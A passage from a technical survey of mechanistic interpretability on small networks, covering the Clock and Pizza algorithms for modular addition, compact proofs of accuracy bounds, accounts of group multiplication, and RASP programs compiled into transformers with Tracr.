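These tests mostly concern outputs, and the researchers define Pizza by its output pattern, not by a particular arrangement of neurons. Any symmetric sum of the sines and cosines of two angles contains the factor `cos h`, so several arrangements could produce the same pattern. The researchers examined one arrangement in detail, in a network without attention that adds the two embeddings and passes them through two ReLU layers. For one of its circles, they found 44 neurons in the first layer whose weighted outputs closely follow a cosine of `2m`, as the derivation requires. Removing the second layer's ReLU left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, so the absolute values must come from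 the first layer.

### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Models A and B are the ends of a range. Zhong and colleagues define the attention rate as a number between 0 and 1 that mixes a head's usual attention weights, computed after softmax, with a matrix of ones:

```
new weights = rate × usual weights + (1 - rate) × 1
```

At a rate of 1 the attention is normal, and at 0 it is constant. If a head would normally weight its inputs 0.9 and 0.1, a rate of 0.5 changes the weights to 0.95 and 0.55.

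The researchers trained many one-layer networks at random attention rates. At a width of 128, networks with low rates mostly learned Pizza and networks with high rates mostly learned Clock, with a clear transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at higher rates. The researchers explain that a network's linear layers become more capable with width, while each attention weight remains a single number. They then trained networks of width 1,024 with normal attention and, after several tries, obtained one that counted as Pizza on both measures. The transition was gradual enough that some networks may use Pizza on some circles and Clock on others.

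Changing only a network's width can therefore change which formula describes it. Adding an equals sign to the input, as Nanda and colleagues did, gave very similar results, so that difference between the two studies probably does not matter here.

Many networks fit neither formula. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if the main directions of variation in its embeddings were almost perfect waves. Every network in the count had perfect accuracy on new pairs, but only 34% of those with one layer passed this test, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings that formed a line or a three-dimensional curve. Because the test is strict, some networks that failed it may still use waves that are less regularly arranged. The researchers left the mechanisms of these networks for later work.

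### A common algorithm for Clock and Pizza

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare the two to versions of breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, that use different data structures but follow the same method.

Their account starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. To add 8 and 11 modulo 15, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately, since 15 is 3 × 5. The sum has remainder 1 modulo 3, which leaves 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 as possible answers. It has remainder 4 modulo 5, which leaves 4, 9 and 14. Only 4 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

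Modulo 15, a cosine wave of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it can pick out the coset 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, where it has the same value. But a prime modulus such as 59 or 113 cannot be split into smaller factors, so a wave peaks at only one number. McCracken and colleagues therefore use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on the wave's circle, even if far apart in ordinary order.

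Take addition modulo 13 with 4 as the answer. Three waves that peak at 4 are positive on these numbers:

```
frequency 1:   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
frequency 2:   3   4   5   9  10  11  12
frequency 5:   1   2   4   6   7   9  12
```

Each list is an approximate coset, and only 4 is on all three. A network adds up the waves instead of intersecting the lists. The sum is 3 for the number 4 and at most 0.71 for any other number. On this account, a network needs a few frequencies whose approximate cosets overlap only at the answer. It can build the waves with either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

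Most of the evidence comes from large-scale curve fitting. For each neuron in the first MLP layer, the researchers fitted the input to the ReLU with a wave in `a` plus a wave in `b` of the same frequency. The fit was good in most cases, whether the network was a Clock, a Pizza or an MLP without attention. They then replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers, trained with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they trained ten networks from different starting weights and counted the combination as a failure if any of the ten lost its perfect accuracy. Most combinations passed, but in transformers the layers after the first also needed waves in `a + b`.

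Two further results test predictions about whole networks. In transformers, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli from 7 to about 4,000. This matches the Chinese remainder theorem, since a number `n` has at most `log₂ n` prime factors. When the researchers trained 5,000 networks on addition modulo 66 (2 × 3 × 11), the networks favoured frequencies with exact cosets. An account based only on angles would not predict that preference.

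The account's central theorem provides less support. It states that first-layer neurons, if they compute waves, are active only on approximate cosets. But the definition of an approximate coset is so broad that any wave satisfies it, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem adds little to the finding that the neurons are waves. The account would be wrong about a network whose neurons were not periodic, or one that needed a number of frequencies proportional to the modulus. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding are of the second kind. They learn every available frequency, 29 for a modulus of 59. With a trained embedding or a second layer, they learn far fewer. McCracken and colleagues discovered this switch but do not know why it happens or how many neurons each frequency requires.

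Swaroop gives some theoretical reason to think that the exact shape of the waves doesn't matter. He proves that idealized ReLU networks with random phases approach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer gets wider, whether they are made from cosines or from square waves, which jump between two values. Because the networks are idealized, the proof shows that both designs can work, but not that training produces them.

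### Is Model B a Clock?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock algorithm does not occur naturally in trained networks. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two models and examined the values going into the ReLU neurons of one frequency. If attention had already added the angles, these values should trace a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point. In Model B, as in Model A, the values instead filled the disc of midpoints, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance.

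A theorem explains this. Suppose every neuron receives a wave in `a` plus a wave in `b`. If the two waves always have the same phase, the neurons together contain only the midpoint of the positions of `a` and `b`. If the phases are independent, the neurons contain the two positions separately, which form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the circle that the Clock requires. An MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side learned the torus.

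To check that Model B was not unusual, the researchers trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. In transformers with either normal or constant attention, these pairs clustered around `a = b`. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.034 apart, while one was 0.17 and the other 0.20 from the MLP that learned the torus.

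This is good evidence that Model B's attention layer does not finish adding the angles. It also fits the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, where the MLP had to supply the products at most of the key frequencies. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of transformer are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also computed gradient symmetricity for their networks. They rate the difference between normal and constant attention as "very strong" in their table but describe the distance as small in their text. They also mention that a few neurons in networks with normal attention respond to `a + b` directly. Model B may well lie between the two algorithms, which would explain why its gradient symmetricity was 33% rather than zero.

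The Clock formula for the logits could still be correct even if this criticism is right. It specifies the output as a wave in `a + b - c`, and the MLP could complete the angle addition that attention leaves unfinished. But the claim about where in the network the addition happens would be wrong.

So far, the support for a common algorithm comes mainly from the group that proposed it. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) extends the account to lists of numbers added position by position modulo a prime. Others have cited the idea without testing it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, presents Clock and Pizza as different solutions and then credits the 2025 work with unifying them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which trains a transformer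 to do modular addition in several artificial languages, still describes the standard network as a Clock. Whether the account also covers other kinds of group is part of a separate dispute, discussed in the next section.

Clock and Pizza are incompatible formulas for one network's logits, and the measurements on Model A show which one fits it. The approximate Chinese remainder account is compatible with either, because it doesn't specify how a network builds its waves. That makes it more likely to hold for the next network, but it predicts less about any particular one. It gives a rough idea of how many frequencies a network will learn for a new modulus, but it doesn't predict that Model A, reduced to one circle, will fail on nearly opposite pairs while Model B will not.

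## Can an explanation in equations be turned into a proof about the network?

A formula can explain 99% of the variance in a network's logits and still mispredict the network's answer when two answers have nearly equal logits. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test than goodness of fit, which is to use an explanation to prove that a network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly.

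### From explanation to guarantee

The proof relies on a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network and returns a lower bound on its accuracy:

```
verifier(weights, explanation)  ≤  true accuracy
```

The bound on accuracy has to hold for every explanation, including false ones. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), which applies the method to another task, points out that otherwise an explanation could just include the statement that accuracy is 100%, and the verifier would output that figure. A valid verifier uses the explanation as a hint about what to calculate and checks it against the weights. A false explanation can therefore make the bound too low, but it can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

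Two verifiers work without any explanation of the network. One always returns a lower bound of 0% on accuracy, which is true of every network and therefore uninformative. The other, brute force, tests every possible input, which would take far too long for most networks. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than brute force.

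Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the verifier carries out on a network's weights. The proof also needs a general argument that the verifier's bounds are valid for any weights, but that argument is short by comparison and researchers have to write it only once.

The verifier assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation", because the verifier in effect sets the unexplained parts of the network to the values that hurt accuracy most, rather than to zero. Suppose an explanation predicts that the right answer's logit leads every other by 10. If the weights imply that each logit is within 3 of its predicted value, the right answer leads by at least 4, and the verifier counts the input as correct. If each logit could be off by 6, the right answer might trail by 2, so the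 verifier counts the input as wrong, even if the network gets it right.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different starting weights to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream and no MLP. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92% on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

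At the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number. In the sequence 12, 47, 50, 3, the number 50 gets about 98% of the attention. Copying then favours 50, because a number raises its own logit by about 22 more than it raises the others. The heads do not reliably copy numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

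Two other parts of the network contribute almost nothing. One is the effect of position on attention; removing it from the attention scores left the average accuracy at 99.93%. The other is the direct path, by which the last number affects the logits without passing through the head.

These small effects can still matter when the largest number's logit is only slightly ahead. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, based on the average figures, 50 gets only 53% of the attention and its logit leads that of 49 by about 1.5. The direct path changes individual logits by up to about 2.5, which could be enough to reverse the order. A proof that calculates the direct path exactly can determine whether the network gets such a sequence right. A proof that saves computation by using a worst-case bound on the direct path has to count the sequence as an error.

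Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving a bound. The table lists five of them and gives, for each, the average bound for the 151 networks and the number of operations, rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
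| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cost of the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It depends on the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. To see how, leave position aside and take the sequence 5, 9, 60, 12. Some wrong answer beats 60 only if a sum of four terms is positive, one for each number in the sequence. Each term is the number's attention weight before normalisation, multiplied by how far copying that number, together with the direct path, favours the wrong answer. Write `A` for the terms of 60 and 12 together, and `u` and `v` for the terms of 5 and 9:

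```
5, 5, 60, 12:   A + 2u
9, 9, 60, 12:   A + 2v
5, 9, 60, 12:   A + u + v
```

The third sum is the average of the first two, so if those are negative, the third is too. A network that gets 5, 5, 60, 12 and 9, 9, 60, 12 right must also get 5, 9, 60, 12 right, so the verifier only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, such combinations. To allow for position, the verifier assumes the least favourable order for each combination.

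This proof uses little of the mechanism. It would be valid even for a head that attended more to small numbers, although the bound would be very weak. To verify the network in less than cubic time, a verifier cannot check every combination of three numbers. It has to examine the parts of the network separately and add up their worst cases. Knowing that small numbers get little attention helps here, because the verifier can then treat every number well below the largest as if it were the most harmful of them, and this weakens the bound only a little.

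Adding up worst cases can greatly underestimate the true worst case. Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the right answer's lead. The first contributes 10 if the largest number is even and 0 if it is odd, and the second does the opposite. The total is always 10, but the sum of the two minimums is 0. To avoid this, one can add the second part's average for each largest number to the first part before taking any minimum. Gross and colleagues' version of this step raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

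Their results also offer suggestive evidence that a tighter bound indicates a more faithful explanation. According to the explanation, attention scores depend only on the number attended to, so the 64 rows of the table of scores, one for each possible last number, should be identical. The rows were nearly identical in all 151 networks, but more so in some than in others. Among proofs of the same type and length, bounds tended to be tighter for the networks that matched the explanation more closely. In the clearest case, the closeness of the match accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds, so much of the variation has other causes.

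Gross and colleagues also report that proofs based on more understanding were shorter. They measured understanding by how few numbers a proof has to read off the network. Brute force has to read about 2³⁰, one for every logit on every sequence, and the cubic proof about 2¹⁴. Some correlation with proof length is expected, because reading more numbers takes more operations. But the parts of the proofs that were hard to shorten also seemed to be those the researchers understood least. For example, they found no shorter way to bound the copying step than multiplying out its matrices in full.

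### Why small errors become large ones

Gross and colleagues identify compounding errors as the main obstacle. Suppose a layer adds up 32 unexplained errors, each equally likely to be +0.01 or -0.01. Most of them cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.06. A verifier that has only the size of the errors must assume that they all have the same sign, which gives 0.32, almost six times as much. If a second layer adds up 32 such totals, the assumed error is 32 times the typical one, and after a third such layer it is 181 times as large.

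This problem appeared even in a network with one layer, because the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. The full table of scores has nearly identical rows. But simplifying each matrix separately, and assuming the errors combined in the worst possible way, gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee on accuracy vacuous.

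They speculate that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors in a network cancel out. A possible remedy is to estimate how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case, but the result would no longer be a guarantee. Larger models have many more layers in which errors can compound, and they contain MLPs and layer normalisation, which these networks lack.

### An MLP that approximates an integral

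Earlier accounts of modular addition explained the MLP least completely. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how the MLP's many neurons, each with a different phase, together double an angle, which is the step the Pizza algorithm requires.

The study concerns Pizza networks, which average the points for the two inputs before the MLP. The networks add modulo 59 and have 512 neurons. As before, `m` is half the sum of the two inputs' angles, and the MLP has to turn it into `2m`. The researchers found that almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency `k` and has a phase `φ` of its own. The neuron's input is proportional to `cos(m + φ)`, and its effect on the logit of `c` is proportional to `cos(w_k c + 2φ)`. The second phase is almost exactly twice the first. Apart from a common factor that depends on `a - b`, the neurons at one frequency therefore contribute:

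```
sum over neurons i of  width_i · ReLU(cos(m + φ_i)) · cos(w_k c + 2φ_i)
```

This is how one would estimate the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the curve's value at `φ_i` and whose width comes from the neuron's weights. With infinitely many neurons at evenly spread phases, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

```
∫ ReLU(cos(m + φ)) · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3) · cos(2m - w_k c)

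=  (2/3) · cos(w_k(a+b-c))
```

The integral runs over a full turn. To derive its value, substitute `θ = m + φ`, which changes the second factor to `cos(2θ + w_k c - 2m)`. The angle-addition identity splits this factor into two parts:

```
cos(w_k c - 2m) · cos 2θ  -  sin(w_k c - 2m) · sin 2θ
```

The sine part integrates to zero, because `ReLU(cos θ)` is the same for θ and -θ while `sin 2θ` changes sign. That leaves `cos(w_k c - 2m)` times the integral of `cos θ · cos 2θ` from -90° to 90°, the range in which `cos θ` is positive. This integral is 2/3.

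The formula also covers cases where the midpoint lies directly opposite the direction `m`. The neurons' inputs then change sign, which has the same effect as adding half a turn to every `φ`. This adds a full turn to `2φ`, so the integral stays the same.

A network has finitely many neurons, so its sum only approximates the integral. To bound the error, the researchers split the ReLU into `x/2` and `|x|/2`. The first part integrates to zero, so they applied the bound to the second. The slope of the resulting curve never exceeds 2, so within each rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these differences, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases, gives a bound that covers every `a`, `b` and `c` at once. Computing the bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons and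 possible answers, while brute force runs the MLP on all 3,481 pairs.

In the network the researchers examined most closely, the bound on the error was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency. A bound of 100% would be no better than assuming the neurons contribute nothing. The actual errors were only 3% to 5%, so the bound is informative but more than ten times too large. The reason is again that errors partly cancel, since some stretches of the curve get too much rectangle width and their neighbours too little. The researchers found no way to calculate the amount of cancellation without a lot of computation.

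They then examined 151 networks with different starting weights. In 100 of these, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. For 82% of the 358 key frequencies in those 100 networks, the actual errors were small, and the bound was informative for nearly all of these. The integral therefore describes most of the networks.

The result bounds the error in one step of the MLP's calculation. It leaves out several smaller contributions to the logits, including the other half of the ReLU and the paths that bypass the MLP, so it does not yet guarantee accuracy.

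Those smaller contributions make the main network's complete logits fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. Clock explains 98% of the variance in the complete logits, and Pizza explains 86%. For the part of the logits that comes from the absolute values, Pizza explains 99% and Clock explains 85%. The researchers trace the difference to weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which, like the extra circles in Model A, help with the pairs that Pizza handles worst. Someone who fitted formulas only to the final logits would have wrongly concluded that this network was a Clock.

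### Three accounts of group multiplication

Addition modulo 113 is a group operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The rearrangements of five objects form a group called S₅, which has 120 elements. Unlike in addition, the order in which elements are combined matters in S₅. Even with three cards A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

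Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine two elements of a group. The networks receive `x` and `y` and have to output `xy`, which for rearrangements means carrying out `y` and then `x`. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve this with representations. A representation assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as combining the elements. For example, this matrix swaps the first two of three cards:

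```
0 1 0
1 0 0
0 0 1
```

A representation can also discard information. The sign representation of S₅ assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and -1 to those that take an odd number. Multiplying the signs of two rearrangements gives the sign of their combination, but it doesn't identify the combination.

On this account, the network looks up matrices for `x` and `y` and multiplies them to get the matrix for `xy`. To compare the result with each candidate `z`, it multiplies the matrix for `xy` by the matrix that undoes `z` and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. When the matrices represent rearrangements of five objects, the trace counts the objects that end up where they started. The trace is 5 if `z` is correct, because undoing `z` returns all five objects to their places, and at most 3 otherwise.

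Networks learn a smaller version, the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices and lowers every trace by 1. The right answer then scores 4 and every wrong answer scores at most 2.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. Rotating by `w_k a` and `w_k b` and then back by `w_k c` gives a matrix whose trace is `2cos(w_k(a+b-c))`. This is twice the Clock formula, so the trigonometric account is a special case of the matrix account.

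In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed most closely, the standard and sign scores explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this approximation reduced the loss by 70%. The number and choice of representations varied across the 50 networks they trained on S₅, as key frequencies do across networks trained on modular addition.

The explanation is weakest on the multiplication itself. The matrix for `xy` accounts for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons that use the standard representation. Removing this matrix raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, so it is clearly important, but the explanation does not show how ReLU neurons produce it.

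In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed a different mechanism for the same task, based on cosets. A typical coset in S₅ consists of the 24 rearrangements that move a particular object to a particular position, such as object 2 to position 5. As Wu and colleagues describe the proposal, a neuron's input from `y` depends only on where `y` moves object 2, and its input from `x` depends only on which position `x` moves to position 5. If the two positions match, `xy` moves object 2 to position 5, and the inputs cancel, leaving the neuron inactive. The neuron is active only when `xy` moves object 2 to another position, so it lowers the logits of those 24 rearrangements relative to the rest, and enough neurons of this kind together rule out every answer except the correct one.

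The approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues propose for modular addition are a looser version of the same idea.

Wu and colleagues found that both groups had observed something real but had missed how the neurons fit together. Their own formula is easiest to follow for the standard representation. The network in effect assigns a number to each of the five positions. It then has a neuron, or several that act as one, for every combination of an object `j` and a final position `i`. The neuron subtracts two of the numbers. One belongs to the position to which `y` moves object `j`, and the other to the position from which `x` moves an object to `i`. With `s[p]` for the number at position `p`, the 25 combinations add up to:

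```
logit(z) = constant - sum over objects j of ReLU( s[x⁻¹(z(j))] - s[y(j)] )
```

`y(j)` is the position of object `j` after the first rearrangement, and `x⁻¹(z(j))` is the position it would need then for `x` to move it to its final position under `z`. For the right answer, the two positions are the same for every object, so every term is zero. For a wrong answer, the same five numbers appear on both sides of the subtraction but in a different order. If the numbers are all different, at least one of the differences is positive, so the logit is lower.

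In an example with three objects, the three positions have the numbers 0, 1 and 3, `y` swaps the first two positions, and `x` swaps the last two. The candidate that leaves everything in place has the differences 0 - 1 = -1, 3 - 0 = 3 and 1 - 3 = -2. Only the second is positive, so this candidate's logit is 3 below the right answer's.

The general formula replaces the five positions with a set of vectors that the representation's matrices rearrange among themselves, and the five numbers with the components of those vectors along a single fixed direction. Wu and colleagues call the set of vectors a ρ-set. For the rearrangements of four objects, the corners of a tetrahedron form one such set.

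The formula also explains why networks learned the standard representation of S₅ more often than another one with matrices of the same size. In the earlier work, Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn the two about equally often. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete set of neurons needs 5² = 25 members for the standard representation and 10² = 100 for the other.

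### Testing the three accounts with proofs

To test their formula, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier that takes a network's weights and a label for each neuron. The verifier uses the labels to build an idealized network that follows the formula exactly. This network's logits depend only on how a candidate differs from `xy`, so the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest by the same amount for every pair of inputs, and one run is enough to measure this margin. The verifier then uses the weights to bound how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones, and it counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible error.

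Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and found a mean accuracy of 100%. The verifier took 0.75 seconds. Its advantage should increase for larger groups, since the running time of brute force grows with the cube of the group's size and that of the verifier with the square. The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The bounds were mostly near 100% or at 0%, with a mean of 50.4%.

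For networks this small, the guarantee is useful mainly as evidence for the explanation. It shows that in these 45 networks, the departures from the formula are too small to change more than 5% of the answers, even if they combine in the worst way. This rules out a large number of exceptions to the formula, which a good fit alone would not.

Wu and colleagues obtained no useful bound from the earlier accounts. A verifier based on cosets returned a bound of 0% in every experiment. The coset account does not mention a bias term, but the bound was still 0% for networks trained without one. The matrix multiplication account, as noted above, does not specify how the neurons multiply, so a verifier would presumably have to run them on every pair of inputs, which a compact proof is meant to avoid.

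### Does a failed bound refute an explanation?

Many of the failures of Wu and colleagues' own verifier occurred because the network did not follow the formula. When they inspected the 100 networks, they found that this was true of 45. In some of these, the neurons did not share a fixed direction, so the numbers assigned to the positions differed from neuron to neuron. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had found a worse solution. In others, some of the required pairs of vectors were missing. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier accounts describe, so checking only those properties would not have shown which networks follow the new formula.

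The mean bound for the other 55 networks was 91.7%. At least ten of these networks had bounds below 95%, although inspection had found neither fault. A bound can therefore be low even when the explanation has no known error.

The coset account shows even more clearly that a failed bound doesn't refute an explanation. Its central observation is correct for these networks. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input has the form their formula requires exactly when it has both the coset property and the property that Chughtai and colleagues reported. But the coset account doesn't specify how active a neuron is when its two inputs don't cancel out, or exactly how much it lowers each logit. The verifier has to assume the worst case for both, which is enough to reduce the bound to 0%. Wu and colleagues conclude only that the account is incomplete.

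They also concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier takes judgement, and a more skilful translation might yield a better bound from the same explanation. In the study by Gross and colleagues, for example, the averaging step doubled a guarantee without any new discovery about the network. It also matters that the people who proposed the third account wrote the verifiers for both it and the coset account. The teams behind the studies described here overlap too. Gross led the first study and co-wrote the other two, and Jaburi, an author of the study on groups, helped single out compact proofs as promising in the comparison of interpretability methods cited earlier.

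In this case, interventions are better at refuting an explanation and proofs are better at supporting one. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions on S₅ networks, such as swapping the two embeddings, reversing the sign of one input and replacing the ReLU with an absolute value. Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks that add modulo 53. Those networks cannot use exact cosets, because 53 is prime, yet every intervention changed their performance in the same direction as in the S₅ networks, and reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to 0% in both. The interventions might have exposed a false account, but their success did little to favour cosets over other mechanisms. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous one does not show whether the explanation is false or incomplete, or the proof is wasteful.

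## How does a RASP program describe a transformer, and what does compiling it show?

Researchers derived the equations in the previous sections from networks they had already trained. With RASP, they can also write the description first, as a program that a compiler turns into the weights of a transformer. The program correctly describes the network's mechanism because the compiler built the network from it.

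In RASP, the language that Weiss and colleagues designed, every program starts from the sequences `tokens`, which is the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. Everything the program computes from them is either another sequence of the same length or a table with one row and one column per position.

| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise operations | Compute a new value at each position from the values already there | MLP |
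| `select` | Marks, for each position, the positions it draws on | Attention pattern |
| `aggregate` | Averages a sequence over the marked positions | The averaging step of an attention head |

Only `aggregate` can move information between positions. RASP also rules out things a standard transformer cannot do. For example, a program cannot repeat a step as many times as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

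### Three lines on a four-letter string

This program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", including the current one:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Take the input "xacx". The first line compares each token with "x" and gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line compares every pair of positions and marks those that are not later than the current one:

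```
                  draws on position
                  0  1  2  3
position 0 (x)    1  0  0  0
position 1 (a)    1  1  0  0
position 2 (c)    1  1  1  0
position 3 (x)    1  1  1  1
```

The third line averages `is_x` over the marked positions in each row:

| Position | Values of `is_x` averaged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

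The program does not depend on the length of the input. A reader can work out that if only the first letter in a string of 1,000 is an "x", the final value will be 1/1,000.

The program also implies a size for the transformer. The program has one `aggregate`, so the transformer needs one attention head, and an MLP has to compute `is_x` before that head runs. Weiss and colleagues' software could draw this layout but did not produce any weights.

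### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner et al.) introduced a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights. The compiler first draws a graph of the program, with one node for each operation, and lists the values that each operation could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed in advance. The compiler then translates each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed blocks, and places each block in a later layer than the blocks it depends on. Finally, it gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices.

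For the program above, the compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, with one for each possible token, one for each position and one that always contains 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. At the start, the first position of "xacx" has a 1 in the dimension for the token "x" and another in the dimension for position 0. The MLP reads the token dimensions and writes 1 or 0 into `is_x`. The attention head uses the position dimensions to compute its attention pattern, averages `is_x` under that pattern and writes the result into `frac_prevs`, which the unembedding reads as the output. Because Tracr always builds layers in pairs, the network also has an attention layer at the beginning and an MLP at the end that do nothing.

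RASP either selects a position or doesn't, but the softmax in an attention head gives every position some attention. To approximate RASP's selection, Tracr adds a marker token to the start of every input, then gives each selected position a score of 1, each unselected position 0, and the marker 1/2. It then multiplies all the scores by 100. At position 2 of "xacx", the three selected tokens score 100 each and the marker scores 50, so each selected token gets one third of the attention and the marker gets less than 10⁻²².

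The marker also handles rows that select nothing, such as the first row of the copying program from the first section. In such a row the marker has the highest score, so it receives the attention.

The RASP operation `selector_width` counts how many positions each row selects, so counting the positions with the same token in "hello" gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. To compile this operation, Tracr uses the marker differently, giving it the same score as a selected token. If a row selects `w` tokens, the marker gets 1/(1 + w) of the attention, and an MLP recovers `w` by taking the reciprocal and subtracting 1. The row for each "l" in "hello" selects two tokens, so the marker gets 1/3 of the attention and the count is 3 - 1 = 2.

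Tracr does not accept every RASP program. For example, it excludes selectors joined with "and" or "or", because a single attention head has no general way to combine them. Programmers can work around this, and Lindner and colleagues compiled a program for every task in Weiss and colleagues' paper. The compiled networks have no layer normalisation.

### Networks with an answer key

An interpretation of a compiled network can be checked against a known correct answer, which is usually missing for a trained network. In the network for `frac_prevs`, a method for finding the important parts should pick out the first MLP and the second attention layer and reject the other two. A method for finding variables should find `is_x` after the first MLP.

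To make such tests easier, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) built *TracrBench*, a set of 121 RASP programs and their compiled networks. GPT-4 tried to write all the programs and got 49 right, and the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. They set aside 20 programs as examples and tested several language models on the remaining 101 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo did best, solving 57 with up to five attempts at each, though it solved 96% of the tasks in Python. They suggest that the models had seen little RASP in training. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

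Tracr compiles some valid programs incorrectly, so a compiled network still needs checking. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore ran each program and its compiled network on 1,000 inputs and compared both sets of outputs with those of a Python function for the same task.

Software can also check a program without running it on examples. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) presents the first automatic method for verifying programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting. The result of such a check applies to a network only as far as the program describes that network. A correct compiler ensures that the program describes the network it produces, but for a trained network researchers have to show that the description is accurate.

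Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used compiled networks as training data. They generated about 533,000 random programs, compiled them, and trained another transformer to recover each program from the weights. They report that this decompiler reproduced more than 30% of 1,000 new programs exactly, and that more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. The two figures come from different ways of running it:

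| What the decompiler gets at each step | Exact copy | Program runs | Functionally equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights and the original program up to that point | 30% | 60% | 41% |
| The weights and its own output up to that point | 26% | 91% | 73% |

When the program is unknown, only the second way is possible, so 26% and 73% are the figures that matter in practice.

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs, even if their steps differ. In one case, a program took the absolute value of a count while another replaced negative values with zero, and the results were the same because a count can't be negative. Equivalence may also be easier to reach than it sounds, since about 60% of a sample of 10,000 of the random programs gave the same outputs as at least one other program in it.

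Thurnherr and Riesen list several obstacles to practical use. The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Its programs are also not easy to read, and a person may need some minutes to work out what 5 to 12 lines do. The largest obstacle is that trained weights look very different from those Tracr produces.

### Compiled weights are too tidy

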